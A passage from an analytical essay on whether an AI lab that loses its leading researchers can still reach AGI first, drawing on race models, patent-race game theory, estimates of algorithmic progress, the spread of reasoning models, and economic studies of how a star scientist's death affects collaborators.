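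| b = 0.5 | 1.83 | 1.43 | 1.41 |
| b = 1 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In an exponential race to a distant goal, almost any advantage in pace is eventually enough for a lab that is behind to overtake the leader. With feedback, a small advantage may never be enough, because the leader's head start keeps raising its growth rate however far away the goal is. The strong form of the optimistic argument therefore implies that catching up is harder. If AI can replace the researchers a lab has lost, b is probably well above zero, and the lab needs a much bigger advantage in chips or methods than it would in an ordinary exponential race.

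*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that goes further, holding that once AI does the research, the capability gap between the leader and the rest can only grow, and at an ever faster rate. The equation supports this for capability, but the gap in time stays constant between two labs with the same k and b. They follow the same curve, so a follower twelve months behind reaches AGI twelve months after the leader, even if the capability gap has been enormous in the meantime. The equation doesn't show whether the leader could use that gap to shut its rivals out. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which is mainly about states, points out that if AGI doesn't give its owner a decisive advantage, the losers may eventually catch up.

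The result also depends on feedback continuing all the way to AGI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines an "intelligence explosion" as capability going to infinity in finite time. It also defines a weaker condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. A lab whose progress speeds up only because it buys more chips each year meets neither definition.

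*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models how such feedback could start and then stop. In the model, gains compound from one generation of AI models to the next only while the research productivity added by a better model outpaces the rising difficulty of further progress. Within one research paradigm, the difficulty eventually grows faster, and the acceleration ends unless a breakthrough makes more progress possible. Near that limit, the leader could be many months ahead but barely more capable, so a fairly small breakthrough at another lab might erase its lead.

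In Burtsev's model, a follower might also win without more chips by shortening the delay before an improvement helps to build the next model. When research is very fast, this delay limits how quickly gains compound, and the maximum rate is inversely proportional to the delay. In that case, other things equal, a lab with a delay of 0.3 years would compound its gains about 1.7 times as fast as one with a delay of 0.5 years. By the same reasoning, if a new research chief has to restart a failed training run, the lab loses months and also the help it would have had from the finished model.

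Growing computing power can reduce the delay caused by slower research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Better models speed up the research, and each lab's computing power doubles every six months regardless of what the lab does. In a scenario where this progress takes 18 months, halving the share of computing power spent on research increases the time to only 22.1 months, because a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. If a lab instead lost 20% of its research productivity, the same formula gives 20.6 months, compared with 22.5 months under plain exponential growth at a 20% lower rate. In this illustrative scenario, a lab with a growing supply of chips can lose a good deal of research ability and arrive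 only a few months late, although that may still be too late if a rival is close.

### Ideas that spread

Labs learn from one another, and a follower has more to learn than a leader. Let g be the follower's distance behind in doublings, and suppose that spillover closes a fraction s of it each month. Then

dg/dt = (1/T_L − 1/T_F) − s × g

where T_F is now the doubling time the follower would manage by its own research. If the follower's own research is slower than the leader's, the gap doesn't grow for ever. It settles where the two terms cancel, at

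g = (1/T_L − 1/T_F) / s

If the lab that slows from a four-month doubling time to five months starts level with a rival that stays at four, then with s = 0.1 its gap eventually settles at half a doubling, or two months. After a year it is 1.4 months behind, compared with 2.4 months if there were no spillover. Copying therefore limits how far the lab falls behind after losing its leaders, provided that it keeps people who can recognise and reproduce what its rivals have done.

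Spillover doesn't put the lab in front, because there is less to copy as the gap closes and nothing left once it has closed. The lab needs faster research of its own to overtake the leader, but spillover then helps it catch up sooner. The lab that doubles every three months against the leader's four would draw level in just under eight months with s = 0.1, compared with twelve without spillover.

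Gan (2026) derives the same limit for two countries in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The leader stays ahead as long as its pace matches or exceeds what the follower could manage without copying. If the leader drops below that pace, the follower eventually passes it, unless the leader finishes first. In the main scenario, the follower is six months behind, copying supplies 81% of its initial progress, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability. The leader could cut capability research from half its computing power to less than 1% and still stay ahead. If it stopped completely, the follower would need twelve months to close the six-month gap, because copying helps less as the gap narrows.

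These numbers come from a scenario Gan chose, not from measurement. He took the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated how much copying they imply. In a simpler version of the calculation, copying supplies 94% of the follower's progress if the lag is four months, but only 58% if it is eight. A lab that gets about half its progress from copying might overtake its rivals after one good idea of its own, which is unlikely if it gets nearly all its progress that way.

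How much labs share with each other also affects the result. In Burtsev's illustrative runs, the gaps between labs that share little grow, because each lab's gains mostly feed its own later research. Where labs share a lot, progress can compound across the group even when no single lab could sustain it alone. Gan's paper on labs assumes that every lab publishes its findings immediately, so all of them work from the same frontier and none can lead. Real labs are somewhere in between, and researchers who change labs also carry knowledge with them. When Noam Shazeer moved from Google to OpenAI, he took what he knew from a follower to a lab ahead of it, whereas in the formula knowledge flows from the leader to the follower.

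### Lucky and unlucky releases

A model may turn out much better or worse than its makers expected, and a few good results in a row could let the lab that is behind overtake the leader. Suppose that each lab releases a model every four months, and that each round of releases shifts the gap between them by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of two months. The two months is a guess, but it is close to the average value of a new record on Epoch's index, which has been about seven weeks of progress. After N rounds, the total shift has a standard deviation of 2√N months.

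If the luck follows a normal distribution, a follower that starts four months behind has these chances of being ahead:

| Rounds of releases | Same pace as the leader | Doubling every 5 months against 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 4 | 16% | 4% |
| 9 | 25% | 3% |
| 16 | 31% | 2% |

A follower that keeps pace has a better chance in a longer race, though never above one half. The slower follower loses another 0.8 months each round, so its chance peaks at just under 4% after about five rounds and then falls. It therefore matters a great deal whether losing leaders slows a lab permanently, because "anything can happen" is a reasonable description of the middle column but misleading for the right-hand one.

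A lab that is behind also has reason to pursue riskier research. If that raises the standard deviation of each round's luck to four months, the lab's chance after four rounds rises from 16% to 31%, or from 4% to 18% with the slowdown. Kan and colleagues allowed that a new team at Google might do better by starting from a blank slate, and taking more risk is one way that could happen. Riskier research could also leave the lab a year behind, but if it cares only about finishing first, coming third is no worse than coming second.

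The table assumes that luck is independent from round to round and that the leader doesn't react. If rivals quickly copy whatever worked, a lucky lead fades too soon to affect who wins. The strongest leaders do react, and economists have studied these reactions since the early 1980s.

### When rivals choose how hard to race

A patent race is a contest in which the first firm to make a discovery takes most of the reward. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when such a race stays competitive and when one firm drives the others out. In the paper's first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has spent on research. The prize is big enough to pay for one firm's research but not for two, and a firm that stops can't rejoin the race.

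In that model a head start of a single day is enough to win without a fight. The reasoning runs backwards from the end:

1. If both firms keep going, the leader is the first to gather enough experience to break even in a two-firm race.
2. From then on the leader will certainly stay in, and the follower, which would lose money, must quit.
3. The follower can foresee this, so it quits at the start and saves its money.

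The follower might have been lucky and made the discovery first, but it gives up because it can never gather more experience than the leader and become the likelier winner.

Fudenberg and colleagues then changed the model so that a follower could jump ahead. In one version, research has two stages. A firm with less experience may get lucky and complete the first stage before its rival, and the former leader may then quit. In the other version, each firm sees its rival's effort only after a delay, and in each period it can take no steps, one cheap step or two expensive ones. A follower one step behind sometimes tries to catch up before the leader notices, but a follower two or more steps behind drops out. As the delay shrinks towards zero, even the smallest lead again decides the contest.

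The two-stage version is closest to the AGI dispute. If present methods can't reach AGI without a preliminary discovery, a lab with less scaling experience might make that discovery first. This helps a weakened follower only if it still has people who could make the discovery, and start-ups that never had a lead have the same opportunity.

The prediction that followers drop out fits AI labs less well. Labs earn money from their models before the race ends, second place can be very profitable, and a company with Google's profits can afford to lose for years. A milder version is plausible, in which a company that doubts it can win puts its resources to other uses. Google's sale of AI chips to Anthropic looks a little like this, although Google may simply be making money.

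Later models made the leader's advantage depend on how hard each side works. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. How much each player values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress all help decide who wins. In this model, a lab that lost its leaders would be less efficient, but it could offset that by valuing the prize more. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, added chance to the race and found that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage race.

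If these results carry over to AI, catching up is harder than the formulas above imply, because the leader has the stronger incentive to spend and will spend more if the follower gets close. A follower with much more money might be an exception, since the firms in these models differ mainly in their position. Google, for example, can outspend Anthropic if it chooses to.

A lead doesn't necessarily carry over from one race to the next, either. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) studied two firms competing for a series of innovations. Intense competition between their products tended to make one firm increasingly dominant, while milder competition could lead the firms to leapfrog each other. The top spot on Epoch's index has changed developers nine times since GPT-4, which looks more like leapfrogging, though OpenAI held it for most of that time. If AGI is a single finish line,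 it would be the last race in the series, and overtaking the winner afterwards wouldn't count.

Recent models add the risk of a disaster, which the patent literature did not need to consider. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that choose at each moment how fast to develop. Both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits whenever the more capable firm is above a safety threshold. The threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than the capability of a firm developing at full speed. Both firms have the same top speed, so a follower can close the gap only if the leader slows down.

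Whether the leader pauses depends on the size of the risk. When the risk is low, both firms race in equilibrium, and the lead never changes. When it is high, the leader may race to a certain distance above the threshold and then pause until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can be an equilibrium, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Even if the leader pauses, the follower only draws level, because tied firms follow the same rule. To pass the leader, it would need something the model excludes, such as a better method or a higher top speed.

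Secrecy weakens the incentive to slow down. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a firm that races while its rival holds back can build a larger lead before the rival responds, so it gains more by racing. In the 1983 model, a delay in seeing a rival's progress helped a follower that was close behind, but here it helps whichever firm is willing to race, which could be a leader whose public models make it look as though it has stopped.

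## Does reaching AGI still need research breakthroughs?

Losing its best researchers hurts a lab much more if AGI still needs a big new idea than if it needs only more of what labs already do, because a lab can't get in front just by copying others' ideas.

### What leading researchers think is missing

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic come closest to saying that present methods will be enough. According to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested by February that AGI could emerge by the end of the decade, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought it might come even sooner. In September Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Neither forecast rules out the need for a breakthrough, because someone who expects AI systems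 to do the research can also expect them to make the breakthroughs. Altman has also become less specific about AGI. Days before OpenAI released Astra, he called it "a very poorly defined term", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

Hassabis wants both more scale and new ideas. In January he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs". He named continual learning (learning after release, which today's models don't do), better memory, better long-term planning and more efficient use of context, the text a model can take into account at once. He allowed that scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but leaned toward thinking it wouldn't be. He was sure that large models of today's kind would be a key component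 of AGI. In April he gave nearly the same list and added that scaling still brought gains, though somewhat smaller ones than at first, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*.

His predicted dates for AGI have changed much more than his list of missing pieces. In February he thought AGI was five to eight years away, which meant 2031 to 2034. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reported that by October he expected it within two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. He may think the missing pieces will come soon, or that they are smaller than he supposed in January. Some of the change could also be rhetoric. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he admitted using some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more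 seriously.

Ilya Sutskever thinks the field has to return to research. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that new ideas had driven the field from 2012 until 2020, that scaling had driven it for the next five years, and that ideas would matter most again from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). His main complaint is that models generalise much worse than people do. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025, wants world models instead of language models. He said before leaving that scaling language models would not produce human-level AI, as the newsletter Transformer reported in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, and he was still saying so in September 2026. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that AGI was about a decade away, partly because models don't remember what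 people teach them.

The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* reports two narrower diagnoses. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models can deduce and generalise from examples, but can't come up with a cause that nobody has yet described. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months, attributes the models' limits to a lack of training data for most economically important skills, and expects labs to spend more than $100 billion collecting it. Ho now sells such data, so he has a financial interest in this view. If he is right, a rich lab can buy much of what it lacks, and losing a chief scientist would hurt it less than if Zahavy is right.

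Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, suggests that automation could make good researchers more valuable. He expects models to surpass people at engineering large computing systems within a few years. That would make experiments much easier to run, but he doesn't think it would change the models themselves very much. Good ideas matter more when anyone can carry them out easily. A lab whose remaining staff are mainly excellent engineers would then lose some of its advantage.

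The disagreement had not narrowed much by the end of November. In a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave a probability of over 50% to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. The researcher Ege Erdil gave it about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

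### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

ARC-AGI-3 should expose some of these weaknesses because it tests models in unfamiliar game-like environments. People can solve every environment, but the best frontier model scored 0.5% when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026. According to ARC Prize's published results, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July and Astra reached 62.7% in September. An adapted set-up raised Astra's score to 99.9%. In that set-up, software around the model supplied some of the memory that Hassabis lists as missing, but only within a game, and playing the game did not change the model.

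Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 in July 2025, and Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Between those dates, Epoch corrected the set and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but corrections can't account for most of such a large rise.

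These results are strong evidence against the view in 2025 that language models had nearly stopped improving. They provide less evidence about whether progress needed new ideas, because labs disclose little about how they train their best models. Astra's scores may come from scale, ordinary engineering, or a discovery that OpenAI has not published.

Both tests also have answers that a computer can check. Adam Hunt, a Cambridge researcher quoted in The Decoder, argues that reinforcement learning works well in such areas because it gets a clear signal of success, while language quality and simple logic stagnate or get worse. He is only about 40% confident in this view. GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong OpenAI model of summer 2026, still succeeded at only about 30% of complex bioinformatics analyses, according to Andrew Ho.

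Hassabis has set a different standard for AGI, "true creativity", which in science includes formulating the right questions as well as answering them, Observer reported. Neither ARC-AGI-3 nor FrontierMath tests that. METR's finding in November that models had designed no useful new evaluations is more relevant, and it suggests that they still lacked this ability. A lab would have to fill that gap to reach AGI by Hassabis's standard, but might not have to under OpenAI's economic definition.

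### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Another approach is to ask how much past progress came from big ideas. Researchers usually measure an improvement in method by the computing power it saves. If a new method needs one tenth of the computing power to reach the same performance, its compute-equivalent gain is tenfold. A lab's "effective compute" is its actual computing power multiplied by this gain, which is the amount it would have needed to reach the same performance with the old method.

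Nobody can observe the overall quality of algorithms directly, so most estimates treat it as whatever is left over. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the usual model as

C = A × T

Here C is capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If capability doubles and training compute doesn't change, the doubling counts as an improvement in A. Economists estimate productivity growth the same way, as the output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

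*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate, based on a comparison of hundreds of language models. It found that algorithmic progress doubled effective compute every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold gain each year (1.8 to 6.3). From 2012 to 2023, the total gain was about 22,000-fold.

Later estimates differ widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found published figures for pre-training from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and gave a best guess of tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Progress is hard to estimate because outsiders know the training compute of too few models and benchmarks go out of date quickly. The 2024 method also assumed that all labs had equally good algorithms at any given time. If the labs with the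 most computing power also had the best algorithms, the method could confuse the effects of the two. By one calculation, true growth could be nine times slower.

A deeper problem with C = A × T is that it treats a better algorithm as equally useful at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers the extreme alternative, in which better algorithms raise capability only while a lab has enough training compute to use them. In that case, a brilliant idea would do little for a lab that was short of chips. A lab with plenty of chips could also keep gaining for years from an existing idea.

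### A few large ideas or many small ones

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They replaced the components of a small modern language model with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the newer components reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, and all the changes together, including the switch to a new type of network, achieved little more than a third of the product of their separate gains.

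They then compared two types of network at different scales. The LSTM, which was standard before 2017, processes text one piece at a time. The Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 and nearly all language models now use, relates all the pieces of a passage to one another at once. The Transformer needed about one eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach an easy performance target, and one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Its advantage grew with scale, whereas the smaller changes gave about the same gain at every scale.

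The other idea whose value depended on scale concerned how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more data. OpenAI's scaling laws of 2020 favoured bigger models. In 2022 DeepMind's paper on a model called Chinchilla showed that labs should increase size and data equally. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues obtained this breakdown:

| Source of gain | Saving in computing power | Doublings | Share of doublings |
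|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of size and data | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
| Smaller improvements | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 11.7 | 100% |

Two ideas account for 88% of the total, which supports the pessimists' claim that breakthroughs matter and are rare. Google lost a contributor to each idea in 2026. Noam Shazeer co-wrote the Transformer paper with seven others, and Oriol Vinyals co-wrote the Chinchilla paper.

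The estimate of 352 depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI calls heroic. The largest Transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and frontier models have many thousands of times more. A small error in how fast the LSTM improves with scale would change the estimate considerably. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that the two ideas still supplied most of the gain when they varied the difference between the scaling trends by a quarter. Their total is also smaller than the 2024 estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better data might explain part of that gap, but they did not test its effect.

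In September 2026, Patel and Han compared the gains from better data and better model designs for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models using different combinations of public methods and datasets from successive years, from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Labs can improve data through steady trial and error, which doesn't seem to need a famous scientist. They can train a classifier to predict which web pages will help, filter the collection, train a model on the result and keep what works.

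The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Patel and Han's comparison starts with GPT-2 in 2019, which was already a Transformer, so it leaves out the largest idea in the other study. Patel and Han also used small models, and they think better designs may have mattered mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a test on small models can't detect. Together, the studies suggest that a rare discovery is followed by years of easier improvements that many competent people can make. Gwern assumes this pattern in his warning about OpenAI.

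Big ideas may also be hard to recognise early. If the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, a cautious manager who saw only small experiments in 2017 would have seen a useful improvement but no reason to stake the company on it. Some ideas could even look worse than existing methods until a lab runs an expensive trial. Computing power and research judgement therefore depend on each other, because the lab needs chips for the trial and someone willing to use them on an unproven idea.

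### How reasoning models spread

A lab doesn't have to invent an idea to use it. The best recent example is the reasoning model. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The other labs' own announcements give these dates:

| Model | Lab | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
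| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Grok 3, with a reasoning mode | xAI | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), explained that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the training method or the data, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly because a rival could have trained a model on it. But rivals now knew that the approach worked and would improve with more computing power, which is a large part of what a research leader has to guess.

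DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, published the weights of its model R1 and described its method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The researchers gave a base model problems in mathematics and programming and rewarded it for correct answers. An early version, trained without worked examples of reasoning, raised its score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, against 79.2% for the full version of OpenAI's o1, released 46 days earlier. The paper also described failed approaches, which saved other labs from trying them. OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor to o1, called o3, by the time R1 came out.

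Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models gave the same gain as using ten times as much pre-training compute. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, so a lab that ignored reasoning would have needed about 20 months of that growth to make up for it. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the first GPT-5 models on the same base model, GPT-4o, and improved its models for 18 months through post-training alone.

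A lab can even take the lead for a while with an idea it copied. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, briefly led Epoch's index in spring 2025. This is good evidence that a lab doesn't have to invent the next method itself. It is weaker evidence about a lab that has lost its leaders, because Google still had Shazeer, Vinyals and Dean at the time. Meta also had money and chips, but the Llama 4 models it released in April 2025 were not reasoning models.

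The release dates also make copying look faster than it was. Reuters reported in November 2023 that some people at OpenAI saw a project called Q* as a possible breakthrough towards AGI, and in July 2024 that OpenAI was developing it under the name Strawberry. If this was the work behind o1, OpenAI had the idea at least ten months before o1-preview and fourteen months before R1. For most of a year, rivals did not know there was something to copy, and once they did, they needed only a few months to copy it.

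### Ideas that rivals couldn't see, or ignored

OpenAI was more secretive about GPT-4. It left the model's size, design, data and training method out of its March 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. Secrecy was probably not the only reason GPT-4 led Epoch's index for so long, since OpenAI had also started early and spent heavily, and rivals already knew the general method.

Keeping the recipe secret only partly protects a lab, because anyone who can use its model can learn from the answers. In distillation, developers train one model to imitate another. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of an earlier model, BERT, with about 3% of the computing power. A follower can use distillation to catch up with models the leader has released, but it can't distil a model the leader uses only internally.

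Continual learning may be the next test of whether a lab can keep a breakthrough secret. In August 2026 Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported claims that Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, had a model that updates itself as it reads. Sutskever has raised $7 billion and hired just over 50 people. The evidence for the claims is weak, since they came from unnamed experts, an investor's remark and a post by a researcher who had used a model from a company he did not name. If they were true, a small company led by OpenAI's former chief scientist would have solved a problem on Hassabis's list, and OpenAI would not have access to the method.

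Labs have also failed to act on ideas that were freely available. Google published the Transformer in June 2017, but OpenAI used it to greater effect. Baidu published a paper on scaling the same year. OpenAI published its own scaling laws in January 2020, and in May described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and showed how much a larger model could do. DeepMind published a comparable model, Gopher, about a year and a half later, and Google followed with PaLM in April 2022. The labs had trained these models some time before publishing them, so the real delay was shorter. Rivals still took far longer to follow GPT-3 than to follow o1, even though OpenAI had published much more about GPT-3.

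By 2024 the other labs had seen that ignoring OpenAI could leave them behind, and they had the chips and trained staff to respond quickly. Waiting for somebody else to prove an idea, as Gwern's lab without taste does, set a lab back a lot in 2020 but fairly little in 2024.

### The cost of copying late

Epoch's growth rates, 14 points a year for the top score and 6 for models without reasoning, give a rough estimate of how far a lab would fall behind if it had to copy a breakthrough. Suppose two labs were level when one released the first reasoning model, and the other took 130 days to copy it, improving at the slower rate in the meantime. The second lab would fall just under 3 points behind, or about two and a half months of progress at the leader's pace. The gap would be smaller if copying gave the second lab the gains it had missed as well as the method.

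A lab that copies the leader two and a half months late can still take first place, because developers have typically held it for about eleven weeks at a time. But if the leader is only a year from AGI, the lab must progress about 20% faster than the leader from then on to get there first.

If AGI needs several more ideas, a lab that is slow to copy each one won't necessarily fall further behind each time. A lab that takes four months to copy an idea can catch up before the next one appears if the ideas come far enough apart, so only its delay on the last idea affects who reaches AGI first. The last idea is the hardest to copy in time, because a lab that believed it was close to AGI would have every reason to keep the idea secret and use it internally. If it kept the secret for ten months, as OpenAI may have done with reasoning, and reached AGI in that time, its rivals would have no chance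 to copy the idea first.

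## How much do organisations lose when leading people leave?

A lab can't find the last idea before AGI, or copy it in time, without people who can recognise it. The labs' own histories are weak evidence of how much a lab loses when such people leave, because there are few labs and their leaders often leave after something has gone wrong. Economists have better evidence from university science and industrial invention, where they can follow thousands of researchers who lost a colleague for reasons unconnected with the work.

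### Why economists study deaths and dismissals

If people tend to leave organisations that are already in trouble, comparing performance before and after they leave makes departures look more harmful than they are. For example, when a lab's models fall behind in the year after its chief scientist resigns, the resignation may have caused the decline. But the chief scientist may instead have resigned because they expected the decline, or a quarrel over computing power may have caused both.

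Sudden deaths avoid this problem because they don't depend on how the research is going. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) point out that other economists had already used deaths this way to study the leadership of companies and even countries. Political dismissals can serve the same purpose. The Nazi government drove Jewish scientists out of German universities regardless of how well their departments were doing.

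Economists still need to know what would have happened without the loss, since researchers' output changes with age anyway. They therefore match each bereaved colleague with a similar person who lost nobody, and calculate

effect = (change in output of bereaved colleagues) − (change in output of matched colleagues)

If the bereaved researchers go from 20 papers a year to 19 while the matched group goes from 20 to 21, the death reduced the bereaved group's output by two papers a year, not one. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate.

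A scientist who resigns may join a competitor, so these studies of scientists' deaths measure what a group loses but not what its rivals might gain.

### Scientists who lost a star

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang selected 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5% of the profession, by their funding, citations, patents and prizes. Between 1979 and 2003, 112 of them died suddenly, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. The economists traced 5,267 of the dead scientists' coauthors, all on the faculty of American medical schools, and matched 96% of them with coauthors of elite scientists who were still alive.

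After the star died, the coauthors' output fell by 8.2% relative to the matched group. The measure counts papers, giving more weight to those in widely cited journals. Some of the loss was papers they would have written with the star, but their output of other papers also fell, by 5.3%. The decline grew gradually, became statistically significant after three or four years, and showed no sign of reversing. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the coauthors took time to use up the star's last ideas, and that many felt the loss only when they next applied for a grant. As a check, they assigned made-up death dates to living stars and found no such effect on those stars' coauthors.

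Losing a working partner explains only part of this, since the average coauthor had last published with the star nine years earlier. Coauthors who had written ten or more papers with the star did not lose significantly more than the others, and some of them seem to have found new partners. The star's connections don't explain much either. Coauthors lost no more when the star had sat on a panel that awarded research grants, and those at the star's institution did no worse than those elsewhere.

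The subject of their research mattered more. Output fell by more than 12% among the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's. The coefficients also imply a fall of about 11% for coauthors of the most heavily cited stars and 3% for coauthors of the rest, though chance could more easily explain that difference. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas.

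That is some support for Gwern's view that a lab can lose its research judgement while keeping its technical skills. But the losses are modest, because even the worst-affected coauthors kept more than four-fifths of their output. Older coauthors lost less, and those more than 25 years past their last degree showed no loss, so a lab with a young staff might suffer more than one with many veterans.

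### Inventors who lost a partner

Industrial invention is closer to the work of an AI lab than university medicine is. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Jaravel, Petkova and Bell used American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger, and 14,150 people who had shared a patent with one of them. Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less and produced 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations, than they otherwise would have.

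The deaths seem to have had little effect on the rest of the company. Jaravel and colleagues examined 13,828 inventors who had worked for the same employer as someone who died but had never shared a patent with anyone in the sample of deaths. They chose firms with fewer than 2,000 employees, where one death should be most disruptive, and still found no sign that disruption of the firm caused the co-inventors' losses. Co-inventors lost the most when they had worked extensively with the person who died, and most of the missing patents were ones the two would have produced together.

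The economists attribute this to team-specific capital, skills and knowledge that are useful only with a particular collaborator. Two people might have it because they suit each other from the start, or because they learn to work together over several projects. The data fit the second explanation better, so a company can't restore a team at once by hiring an equally able stranger. Even inventors who had lost nobody took on few new partners, and those partners contributed to only a quarter of their later patents.

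Teams can also survive a change of employer. Jaravel and colleagues examined teams that applied for a patent in 2002, along with the members' other patents from 1997 to 2007. About 30% of those other patents included another member of the same team. Among those owned by a different organisation, the share was about 22%. A group that leaves an AI lab together, as Dean and his three colleagues left Google, can therefore take its team-specific capital with it. The lab loses more than if they had left separately, and their new company starts with people who already work well together.

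In the two studies, the star scientists' survivors lost mainly ideas, while the inventors' survivors lost mainly a practised partnership. The samples probably explain much of this difference, because the stars came from the top 5% of a profession, while the inventors who died had applied for an average of only 2.5 patents each. Jaravel and colleagues did find that unusually successful inventors raised their partners' output in the way a star scientist does, but this did not drive the average result. The study of stars is therefore the better guide to losing a chief scientist, and the study of inventors to losing the mid-career staff whom FutureSearch considers a lab's durable advantage.

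Other estimates are of similar size. Jaravel and colleagues cite a 16% fall in collaborators' output after the death of a star immunologist. They also cite research on the Nazis' dismissal of scientists, which found that losing a coauthor of average quality cut a scientist's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry.

### Newcomers in the star's field

A star scientist's death may hurt collaborators but help the field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) takes its title from a remark attributed to the physicist Max Planck, that new truths win because their opponents eventually die. The economists studied 452 life scientists who died while still active, some suddenly and some after a long illness. They used software that compares titles, abstracts and keywords to divide these scientists' work into 3,076 narrow subfields, which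 they compared with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive.

| Authors of papers in the star's subfields | Share of papers before the death | Change after the death |
|---|---|---|
| Former collaborators | 11% | −20.7% |
| Everyone else | 89% | +8.6% |
| All authors | 100% | +5.2% |

The 5.2% rise for all authors is not clearly different from zero, but it is consistent with the figures for the two groups. Collaborators wrote few of the papers, so the steep decline in their output removed only about 2% of the total, while the smaller percentage rise among everyone else added nearly 8%. Five years after the death, the newcomers had fully made up for the collaborators' missing papers.

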